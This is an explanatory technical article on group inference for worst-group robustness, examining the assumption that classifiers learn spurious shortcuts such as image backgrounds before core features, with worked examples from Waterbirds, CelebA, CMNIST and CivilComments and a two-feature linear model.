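# The assumption that shortcuts are learned before core features when groups are inferred without annotations

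## What are shortcuts, groups and group inference?

Group inference is a machine learning technique for training classifiers that stay accurate on unusual examples. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph, and it learns to do this from examples with known labels. These training examples often contain patterns that match the label only because of how people gathered the data. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier can score well by detecting only the water and then fail on a duck in a forest. When engineers know which training examples break the pattern, fairly simple remedies work. Group inference is for the more common case where nobody has recorded this, so the method has to guess it from the mistakes or internal features of a first model trained in the ordinary way. The guess relies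 on the assumption that this first model learns the misleading pattern before it learns to recognize the bird itself.

### The Waterbirds example

Most work on the problem uses the Waterbirds image dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

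The bird is the **core feature**, the property of the input that defines the label and keeps predicting it in new settings. The background is the **shortcut**, which many papers call a "spurious feature", a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The **spurious attribute** is the variable that records each example's value of the shortcut, here land or water. A **group** is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The shortcut agrees with the label in the majority groups but not in the minority groups.

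The four groups differ greatly in size. The counts below come from *SAGE* (2026). The last column gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background.

| Group | Kind | Training images | Test images | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | majority | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
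| Waterbird on water | majority | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | minority | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | minority | 56 | 642 | 0% |

The training set has 4,795 images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the test set so that they had enough minority images to measure accuracy on them reliably.

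### Average and worst-group accuracy

Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups, $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, $n$ for the size of the whole training set, and $\mathrm{acc}_g(f)$ for the share of test examples in group $g$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly. The two scores that this literature reports are

$$\mathrm{Avg}(f)=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_g(f),\qquad \mathrm{WG}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{acc}_g(f).$$

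**Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest test accuracy of any group. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so it estimates the classifier's accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups.

The background-only classifier on Waterbirds has an average accuracy of (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 95.0%, but a worst-group accuracy of zero. Without the weights, it gets exactly half of the raw test images right, which is no better than chance. A second imaginary classifier that ignores the background and recognises 90% of the birds in every group would have an average five points lower, but most people would rather deploy it.

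Ordinary training optimises something close to the average. Its name is **empirical risk minimisation (ERM)**, and it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the mean loss over the training set,

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction for example $x_i$ moves away from its label $y_i$. On Waterbirds only 240 of the 4,795 terms in that sum come from minority groups.

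In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a standard image network trained by ERM to convergence labelled every training image correctly, including those in minority groups. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When they stopped training after a single pass over the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. These are close to the background-only classifier's 95% and 0%. Accuracy figures cannot prove that the network was using the background, but it is hard to think of another simple rule that would produce both numbers.

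ERM's worst-group accuracy varies a lot with tuning. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports 72.6% for ERM, while *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 85.5%. Both teams chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, and Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations per method. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons across papers.

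### The other datasets

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs, and the usual task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. Its 162,770 training images show 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, the group on which classifiers do worst.

CMNIST (Colored MNIST), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), consists of handwritten digits in red or green. The label is low for digits 0 to 4 and high for 5 to 9, but each label is flipped with probability 25%, so the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, about 85% overall, but only 10% of the time at test.

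CivilComments is a set of online comments, and the task is to predict whether each one is toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White. In the training set of 269,038 comments, 16.4% of those that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

These datasets differ in which feature better predicts the training labels. In Waterbirds, the core feature determines the label, and the shortcut predicts it almost as well. In CMNIST, the shortcut is the better predictor, so minimising average loss favours it. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) reports that ERM reached 86.3% accuracy on CMNIST's training data but 13.8% on its test data, where a classifier that recognised shapes perfectly would reach 75%.

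In CelebA, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier that used only gender would do best by always predicting "not blond". Relying on the shortcut can therefore only mean that gender shifts the classifier's score, while the prediction also depends on hair. The word "minority" is also awkward here, because women without blond hair go against the supposed correlation but are the largest group. Liu and colleagues list them as a minority group, while noting that blond men are far fewer.

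CivilComments has two versions. The official score is the worst score across 16 overlapping groups, each pairing an identity with a label. Many training methods instead use four groups, which pair the label only with whether a comment mentions any identity. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists both versions, and the smallest group has 1,003 comments in the 16-group version and 12,731 in the four-group version. All four datasets remain in use, and the experiments in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) cover exactly these four.

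### Training with group labels

When the group of every training example is known, the simplest remedy is **group balancing**. One method discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 56 images per group and 224 in all. Another keeps every example but draws from each group equally often, so each waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Either way, the background agrees with the label in half of the examples the network trains on, so it does not help predict the label.

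**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the objective instead of the data. It replaces the mean over all examples with the mean loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises each group's weight according to that group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the network with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. Groups with high loss therefore have more influence on the parameters until their loss falls closer to that of the other groups.

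The main point of Sagawa and colleagues' paper is that Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training example, because the loss is then near zero in all groups and minimising the largest group loss has little further effect. With default settings on CelebA, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ERM. When they penalised large parameters much more heavily than usual, which stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

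Which remedy is better remains somewhat unsettled. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues found Group DRO ahead of balanced sampling on Waterbirds, 91.4% to 88.0%. Idrissi and colleagues found the reverse in 2021, with 89.1% for discarding examples and 87.1% for Group DRO, a gap smaller than the spread across Group DRO's own runs. Averaged over their four datasets, Group DRO still led by 1.7 points, but that lead came entirely from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, then found balancing ahead on four of five image datasets, all except CelebA. The two remedies mostly differ by a few points, whereas either can beat untuned ERM by tens of points, so knowing the groups matters more than the choice of remedy.

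### Training without group labels

The groups are usually unknown. Labelling them is expensive. For CivilComments, for example, Liu and colleagues point out that annotators have to mark every identity each comment mentions. Creager and colleagues add that privacy rules can make the information unavailable, and that when there are many records, such as the hospital, department and scanner behind a medical image, it may be unclear which to divide the data by. More basically, somebody has to know about a shortcut before anyone can annotate it. Waterbirds is unrepresentative because the researchers pasted in the shortcut themselves, so they already had the group labels.

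Group inference replaces the missing group labels with guesses, in two stages. First, an engineer trains an **identification model**, usually by ERM and often for a short time, and uses its errors, losses or internal features to guess each training example's group. Then the engineer trains the final model with a robust method such as Group DRO or balanced sampling, using the guesses in place of true group labels. Most of these methods still need known groups on a smaller held-out set to choose settings such as the length of the first stage.

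The simplest way of guessing is to collect the training examples that the identification model gets wrong, called the **error set**. If the identification model were the background-only classifier, its error set on Waterbirds would be exactly the two minority groups, the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. Counting each of those 240 images 19 times in the second stage would give 3,496 landbirds on water against 3,498 on land, and 1,064 waterbirds on land against 1,057 on water. The background would then carry almost no information about the bird, without anyone having labelled the backgrounds.

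Suppose instead that the identification model had learned to recognise birds. Its error set would contain blurred photographs and unusual species from all four groups. Counting each of these examples 19 times might make the final model better at blurred photographs, but the background would still predict the label about as well as before. The second stage runs the same way in both cases, so it would not reveal that the groups are wrong.

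The accuracy of the inferred groups therefore depends on what the identification model has learned when the engineer uses it. In 2021 Liu and colleagues reported that models whose training stops early seem to rely consistently on the shortcut in their datasets, but left open why. Joshi and colleagues later wrote that group inference methods exploit this behaviour, and found that the inferred groups become less accurate when a network learns the shortcut more slowly. The **shortcut-first assumption** is that at some point in training the identification model relies on the shortcut and not yet on the core feature.

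## Where do the methods assume that the shortcut is learned first?

Every group inference method has a step that uses a first model's losses, mistakes or predicted labels to infer each example's group. This step assumes that the model learned the shortcut first. The steps before it are ordinary training, and the steps after it would work equally well with true group labels.

### Learning from Failure

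Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) began *Learning from Failure* by testing whether a correlation in the training data always misleads a network. They coloured the MNIST digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had that digit's own colour, then trained networks to name either the digit or the colour. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, by giving each kind its own type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. In the test images, the two properties were unrelated.

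| Network learns to name | Property correlated with it | Test accuracy after correlated training | Test accuracy after uncorrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The networks that learned to name colours were unaffected by the digits, although the digit predicted the colour 99% of the time. Nam and colleagues call a correlation "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on the test images and "benign" if it does not. They explain that a correlation is malignant only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. But they mostly infer ease from the drop in accuracy, which is also what they want to explain. In an appendix, they varied the ease directly by making the damage to the images more severe, and accuracy on objects fell from 35.4% to 22.7%.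 But heavier damage also hides the object, so this changed the difficulty of both features at once.

The training losses fit their explanation better. When the correlation was malignant, the loss on majority images fell quickly to nearly zero, while the loss on minority images rose before it started to fall. When the correlation was benign, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

Learning from Failure turns this gap into weights. It trains two networks side by side, a "biased" network $f_B$ and a "debiased" network $f_D$, and repeats three steps on each batch of images:

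1. Update $f_B$ with a loss that favours examples it already gets right.
2. Compare the two networks' losses on each example to get a weight.
3. Update $f_D$ with the ordinary loss multiplied by that weight.

The loss in step 1 is **generalised cross-entropy**. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The generalised version and its gradient are

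$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Nam and colleagues set $q=0.7$. An example with $p_y=0.9$ then keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient and an example with $p_y=0.1$ keeps only 20%, so whatever $f_B$ picks up early pulls further ahead. The weight in step 2, the relative difficulty, is

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}.$$

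Suppose a green 3 appears among digits that are nearly always red. If $f_B$ relies on colour, its loss on this image might be 2.3 while the loss of $f_D$ is 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.96. For a typical red 3, the losses might be 0.02 for $f_B$ and 0.5 for $f_D$, which gives a weight of 0.04.

The assumption enters in step 2, where a large loss under $f_B$ is taken as a sign that an example belongs to a minority group. Generalised cross-entropy amplifies whichever feature is easy, so the method still needs the shortcut to be the easier one. If digits were easier than colours, $f_B$ would become a very good digit classifier and the large weights would go to badly written digits. The special loss keeps $f_B$ from learning the core feature as well. When Nam and colleagues replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on the coloured digits was 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% of a single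 ordinary network, whereas the full method reached 74.0%. With ordinary cross-entropy, $f_B$ had already learned some of the digits, so its losses no longer separated the groups clearly enough to be useful.

Nam and colleagues state the premise openly. They describe it as yes-or-no human knowledge about whether the bias in a given dataset follows the pattern they observed, and argue that providing it takes much less work than labelling every example.

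### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, needs no special loss. The engineer

1. trains an identification model by ERM for $T$ epochs (passes over the training data);
2. collects this model's error set $E$;
3. builds a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example;
4. trains the final model on it by ERM, from the start.

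The settings that did best on group-labelled validation data were $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ on Waterbirds, and $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$ on CelebA. Stopping at $T$ matters because a large network trained for long enough gets every training example right, leaving $E$ empty.

Step 2 assumes that the shortcut is learned first. Liu and colleagues justify this by observing that ERM models of sufficiently low complexity fit the groups with an easy shortcut and fail on the others. Steps 3 and 4 only multiply the examples in the error set and train, so how much the multiplication achieves depends on the make-up of that set.

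Suppose the identification model misclassifies 300 Waterbirds images, 180 from the minority groups and 120 from the majority groups. These counts are invented. The error set's precision, the share of its images that are from minority groups, is 180/300 = 60%. Its recall, the share of all minority images that are in the error set, is 180/240 = 75%. If a group has $n_g$ images, $e_g$ of them in the error set, and each error-set image is used $\lambda$ times, the final model trains on $n_g+(\lambda-1)e_g$ images from that group, counting repeats.

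| Group | Training images | In the invented error set | Share, $\lambda=1$ | Share, $\lambda=20$ | Share, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 80 | 73.0% | 47.8% | 33.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 40 | 22.0% | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 132 | 3.8% | 25.7% | 38.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 48 | 1.2% | 9.2% | 13.9% |

Before upweighting, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 2% of those with a land background. With $\lambda=20$ the weighted percentages are 40% and 16%, so the background still helps predict the bird type. With $\lambda=100$ they are 27% and 30%, so it helps very little.

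As $\lambda$ grows, the minority share approaches the precision of the error set, here 60%, so no choice of $\lambda$ can make up for low precision. If the 300 errors were a random draw from the training data, about 15 of them would be minority images, and the minority share would stay at 5% for any $\lambda$. Recall determines how many distinct minority images carry the extra weight.

The real error set was messier than the invented one. Liu and colleagues report that it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM does worst, and that these images made up 19.1% of the set. These and their other ratios imply an error set of about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. Over half of the set came from one majority group, waterbirds on water. For the two minority groups together, precision was about 46%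 and recall about 49%.

Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the presence of waterbirds on water in the error set to the rarity of the waterbird label, which covers 23% of the training images, so that a lightly trained model tends to predict "landbird". These images seem to have helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when they were removed from the error set. The arithmetic above suggests a reason. With all 257 images counted 100 times, 68% of water backgrounds and 56% of land backgrounds show a waterbird. Without the waterbirds on water, the first figure drops to 13%, and the background again predicts the label, but with water now indicating a landbird.

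Liu and colleagues also tested something close to a perfect error set by using the true group labels to upweight exactly the minority images. Worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, against 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. The method's good scores are therefore weak evidence that its error set matches the minority groups. Some of the gain comes from upweighting the rarer label, which would help even if the identification model had not learned the shortcut.

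### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL)

EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, arrives at its groups by a more mathematical route. It builds on invariant learning, in which the training data come divided into "environments", such as photographs from different places, and the aim is a model whose outputs mean the same thing in each of them. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, the condition for two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

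$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every } h.$$

Among all images that get the same output, the label should be equally likely in both environments. Creager and colleagues had no environments, so they turned the problem round: fix a model and search for the division of the data that breaks the condition most badly. The steps are:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
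2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to environment 1, and $1-q_i$ of belonging to environment 2, and adjust these probabilities to maximise the violation.
3. Draw a definite environment for each example from its probability.
4. Train a new model from scratch with a method that uses environments, such as Group DRO.

To measure the violation in step 2, multiply the reference model's scores by a number $w$, which starts at 1. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes as $w$ increases. The search maximises

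$$\frac{1}{N}\Big|\sum_i q_i\,g_i\Big|+\frac{1}{N}\Big|\sum_i (1-q_i)\,g_i\Big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples.

With two classes, raising $w$ makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the loss on examples that the model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. So $g_i$ is negative for correct examples and positive for mistakes. The two sums are largest in magnitude when no terms cancel, so the best split puts the reference model's mistakes in one environment and all other examples in the other. These mistakes are the error set of Just Train Twice. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues found that a faster version of the search consistently split the comments by whether the reference model had got them wrong.

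Their Proposition 1 gives the best reference model. Take a label $y$, a shortcut $z$ and a core feature $v$, each 0 or 1. If the environments differ in how often $y$ agrees with $z$, the reference model that violates the condition most uses only $z$. Conversely, if the reference model uses only $z$, a split that violates the condition most puts the examples with $y=z$ in one environment and those with $y\neq z$ in the other.

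To prove this, suppose the model outputs $z$. Among examples with $z=1$, the labels are all 1 in the first environment and all 0 in the second, so the expected labels differ by 1. For $z=0$ the labels are reversed and the difference is again 1, the largest possible with labels of 0 and 1. In CMNIST's two ready-made environments, where colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, the difference for a colour-only model is 0.1.

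Every line of this proof still holds if $z$ and $v$ are exchanged, as long as some labels disagree with the core feature. A reference model that used only the core feature would also reach a difference of 1, with the mislabelled examples as the second environment, and step 4 would then train the final model to ignore the core feature. So the proposition describes what EIIL can do with a shortcut-only model, but gives no reason to expect that the reference model will be one. EIIL assumes this in step 1, where the reference model is chosen. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL did poorly on a version of CMNIST with few flipped labels, where ERM learned the shapes.

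They trained the reference model differently on each dataset. On Waterbirds they trained it for a single epoch, because longer training gave worse results, and suggested that ERM focuses on the background early in training. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, against 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for Group DRO with true groups. On CMNIST they could train it for as long as the final model, because colour predicts the noisy labels better than digit shape does and ERM keeps relying on it. On that dataset the method needs the shortcut to be more predictive than the core feature, and it doesn't matter which of the two is learned first.

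On CivilComments, both EIIL and Liu and colleagues' method appear to have balanced the labels without finding the shortcut. The reference model that Creager and colleagues selected by validation accuracy gave the same answer to every comment, so its predictions did not depend on demographic identity, and its mistakes were all the comments with the other label. EIIL's environments were therefore the toxic and the non-toxic comments, yet worst-group accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. Liu and colleagues' error set is also divided largely by label. Toxic comments of all eight identity types are about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data, and non-toxic ones are less than a tenth as common.

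### Correct-N-Contrast

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the first model's predicted label as a guess at the spurious attribute, so an image classified as "waterbird" counts as having a water background. This guess assumes that the first model learns the shortcut first. The second model then learns to give similar internal features to images with the same label but different predictions, and dissimilar features to images with different labels but the same prediction. The paper reports that the guesses are 94.7% accurate on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. If the Waterbirds figure refers to the training images, it is weak support for the assumption, because the bird and the background agree in 95.0% of those images and a perfect bird classifier would therefore score 95.0%. The CelebA figure is more informative, since perfect predictions of hair colour would match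 gender only 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of bad guesses on a coloured-digit dataset by replacing the true colours with random ones. With a quarter replaced, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2% for Correct-N-Contrast and from 78.4% to 43.6% for Just Train Twice.

### Five claims inside the assumption

The shortcut-first assumption, as these methods use it, bundles five claims, and the failure of any one can spoil the inferred groups.

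1. *The network learns the shortcut earlier than the core feature.* Nam and colleagues' own experiment has cases where this is false, such as the networks that named colours correctly whatever the digit. The mistakes of such a network are hard or mislabelled images from any group.

2. *There is a period in which the network does not use the core feature.* This is a stronger claim, because a network could pick up the background slightly before the bird and then use both. The Waterbirds error set looks like such a mixture. By the counts above, the identification model answered "landbird" for 87% of the waterbirds on land and 13% of those on water, so the background mattered a great deal. But among images with a water background it also answered "landbird" for 63% of the landbirds and 13% of the waterbirds, which a model that saw only the background could not do. Some of those correct answers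 may come from memorising individual training images.

3. *The model still gets minority examples wrong when someone reads its predictions.* A network can rely on the background for many epochs and then memorise the 56 waterbirds on land one by one. It still fails on many new waterbirds on land, as the fully trained networks of Sagawa and colleagues did, but its training errors no longer give the group away. Just Train Twice reads the errors once, after $T$ epochs, whereas Learning from Failure keeps a running average of the losses throughout training, so the two are exposed to this problem in different ways.

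4. *The training data contain minority examples.* Nam and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both state this as an assumption. If the shortcut is fully correlated with the label, a model that uses only the shortcut makes no training errors, and there is nothing to upweight. One of Nam and colleagues' own tests comes close to this. They collected photographs of six actions, such as climbing, and put those in the typical place (a rock wall, for climbing) in the training set and the rest in the evaluation set. Learning from Failure still raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. Unless the annotators let some untypical places through, that gain must come from something other than upweighting minority images, perhaps from the extra weight on hard images in general.

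5. *The shortcut can be read from the model's outputs or features.* A network may use the shortcut without its mistakes showing which examples have it. The gender-only classifier on CelebA, which always answers "not blond", would have every blond person in its error set, men and women alike. Liu and colleagues' measured error set is not far from that. It contains 94.7% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of it, and about three quarters of it are blond women, who belong to a majority group. Clustering methods do not rely on mistakes. GEORGE clusters the network's internal features, and SPARE clusters the examples of each class by the network's outputs early in training. Both work only if examples with the same value of the shortcut lie close together in those features or outputs.

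## Why would a network learn the shortcut first?

A network might learn the shortcut first because the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. The shortcut is the better predictor in CMNIST but not in Waterbirds, where the bird predicts the label better than the background does. Predictive value alone therefore can't explain why a network trained on Waterbirds learns the background at all. The usual explanation is that backgrounds are easier to learn than birds, so most of the case for the shortcut-first assumption is evidence that ease of learning can outweigh predictive value.

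### Predictivity and ease of learning

**Predictivity** is how often a feature agrees with the label in the training data. **Ease of learning** is how quickly gradient training learns a feature of a given predictivity. Natural datasets rarely let researchers change one without changing the other, so the cleanest experiments use artificial data.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on combinations of digits, so no single digit is informative. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in every dataset, while the easy feature agreed with it 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. To see whether a trained network relied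 on one feature, they tested it on strings in which the other no longer predicted the label.

When the easy feature was barely predictive, the networks relied on the hard one, so they could learn it. But when the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature. This lowers accuracy even on data that resemble the training set. If the two features err independently, the hard one is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree.

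Hermann and Lampinen also measured how easily properties of an image could be recovered from a network before training. They passed images of shapes in various textures and colours through untrained networks. A linear classifier reading the networks' internal features identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture, so colour was the most **linearly recoverable**. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties both perfectly predicted the label. The property that was easier to recover before training was also easier to recover afterwards. When colour and shape both predicted the label, training one architecture made shape harder to recover than it had been in the untrained network. Because Hermann and Lampinen measured ease before training, their measure is better evidence than the one Nam and colleagues inferred from accuracy.

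In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a feature's predictivity separately from its ease, which they call "availability" and define as whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. Each example started as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature, whose signs agreed with the label at a chosen rate. They multiplied each number by its own scale and spread both over a 100-dimensional input. A feature with a larger scale takes up more of the input, much as a background fills more of a photograph than a bird does. Because the two numbers are correlated, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut a little, so they measured how much more the network relied on it than that classifier did. When the shortcut's scale was 64 times larger than the core feature's, deep networks relied too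 heavily on the shortcut, even though its predictivity was 85% and the core feature's was 90%. The over-reliance grew with depth, and linear networks showed little of it.

Their theory gives a rough estimate of how much extra scale makes up for lower predictivity. Let $a$ be a feature's scale and $\mu$ its average size before scaling, in standard deviations, which is 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for 85%. In a wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the prediction is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. A shortcut with 85% predictivity would therefore need a scale only 24% larger to match a core feature with 90%. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than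 for its size.

They ran a similar test on Waterbirds images. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 99%, raised the background's predictivity in steps, and trained a standard image network at each step. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took the colour out of the background, so the background's relative size and its colour seem to be part of what makes it easy to learn.

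### Simplicity bias

Many researchers describe these results as **simplicity bias**, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions even when more complex ones would also fit. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports the best-known experiments. Its artificial datasets consist of blocks, each of which can predict the label by itself. A block is simpler if a piecewise linear classifier needs fewer straight pieces to do as well as possible using only that block. One dataset combines a linear block with several "5-slab" blocks, where the two classes occupy five alternating bands. Another combines one 5-slab block with several 7-slab blocks. A third joins images of handwritten digits (MNIST) to small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and both halves indicate the same label.

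To find out what a trained network used, the experimenters randomised one block at a time across the test examples. After they randomised the simplest block, the networks' scores had an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the joined images, four different architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Randomising the photographs had no effect on their outputs, although one of the four reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

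Later work repeated the result with other networks. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a standard 18-layer image network trained on joined images predicted the digit's label for about 99% of test images. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative.

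Group inference needs a first-stage model that completely ignores the core feature. However, the digits in these experiments are fully correlated with the label, so a model that relies on them would leave the error set empty. The experiments also mostly describe networks at the end of training, whereas the shortcut-first assumption is about some point before then.

Direct evidence about the order is more limited but mostly agrees. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a 50-layer image network on Waterbirds and tested it every few epochs on whole images, birds without backgrounds and backgrounds without birds. Its outputs settled much sooner for the backgrounds than for the birds. Their measurements cover only landbirds on land, the largest group. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from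 an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour almost immediately and came to rely mainly on the digit only later.

The order in which a network learns features may also affect what it ends up representing. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), easy features account for more of the variation in a network's internal representations than hard ones do. The gap vanished when the networks had learned the hard feature beforehand and the analysis counted every input pattern relevant to it. The paper attributes the gap partly to networks learning hard features later, and partly to hard features having more possible encodings.

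### A linear model with two features

A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show how ease and predictivity combine. Let the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with $a=y$ for a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. The input is

$$x=(\beta_c\,y,\ \beta_s\,a),$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the scales of the core feature and the shortcut. The core feature always gives the right label. The model is $f(x)=w_c\,\beta_c\,y+w_s\,\beta_s\,a$, both weights start at zero, and training minimises the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$.

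At the start $f(x)=0$ for every example, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ is $-y/2$. To get the gradient for each weight, multiply by the matching input and average over the data. The average of $y\cdot y$ is 1, and the average of $y\cdot a$ is $\alpha-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha-1$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=-\frac{\beta_c}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s}=-\frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}.$$

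One gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore gives $w_c=\eta\beta_c/2$ and $w_s=\eta\beta_s(2\alpha-1)/2$. The shortcut's weight grows faster when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

Group inference depends on the model's mistakes, however, and these depend on each weight multiplied by its input. After the first step,

$$y f(x)=\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\beta_c^2\pm\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)\Big],$$

with a plus sign for majority examples and a minus sign for minority examples. The model is right when this quantity is positive, so it always classifies the majority correctly. It gets the minority wrong when

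$$\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c^2.$$

The condition for mistakes is weaker than the condition on the weights. Since $2\alpha-1$ is at most 1, the shortcut's weight can grow faster only if $\beta_s>\beta_c$. Multiplying the larger side of the weight condition by $\beta_s$ and the smaller side by $\beta_c$ then preserves the inequality, so the condition for mistakes also holds. But the model can make mistakes even when the core weight is larger. With $\alpha=0.95$, $\beta_c=1$, $\beta_s=1.08$ and $\eta=0.1$, the first step gives $w_c=0.0500$ and $w_s=0.0486$. The value of $yf(x)$ for minority examples is $0.0500-0.0486\times1.08=-0.0025$, so the model gets all of them wrong.

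The table gives the ratio $\beta_s/\beta_c$ that each condition requires.

| Share of examples with $a=y$ | Shortcut weight grows faster above | Minority misclassified above |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 95% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 5.00 | 2.24 |

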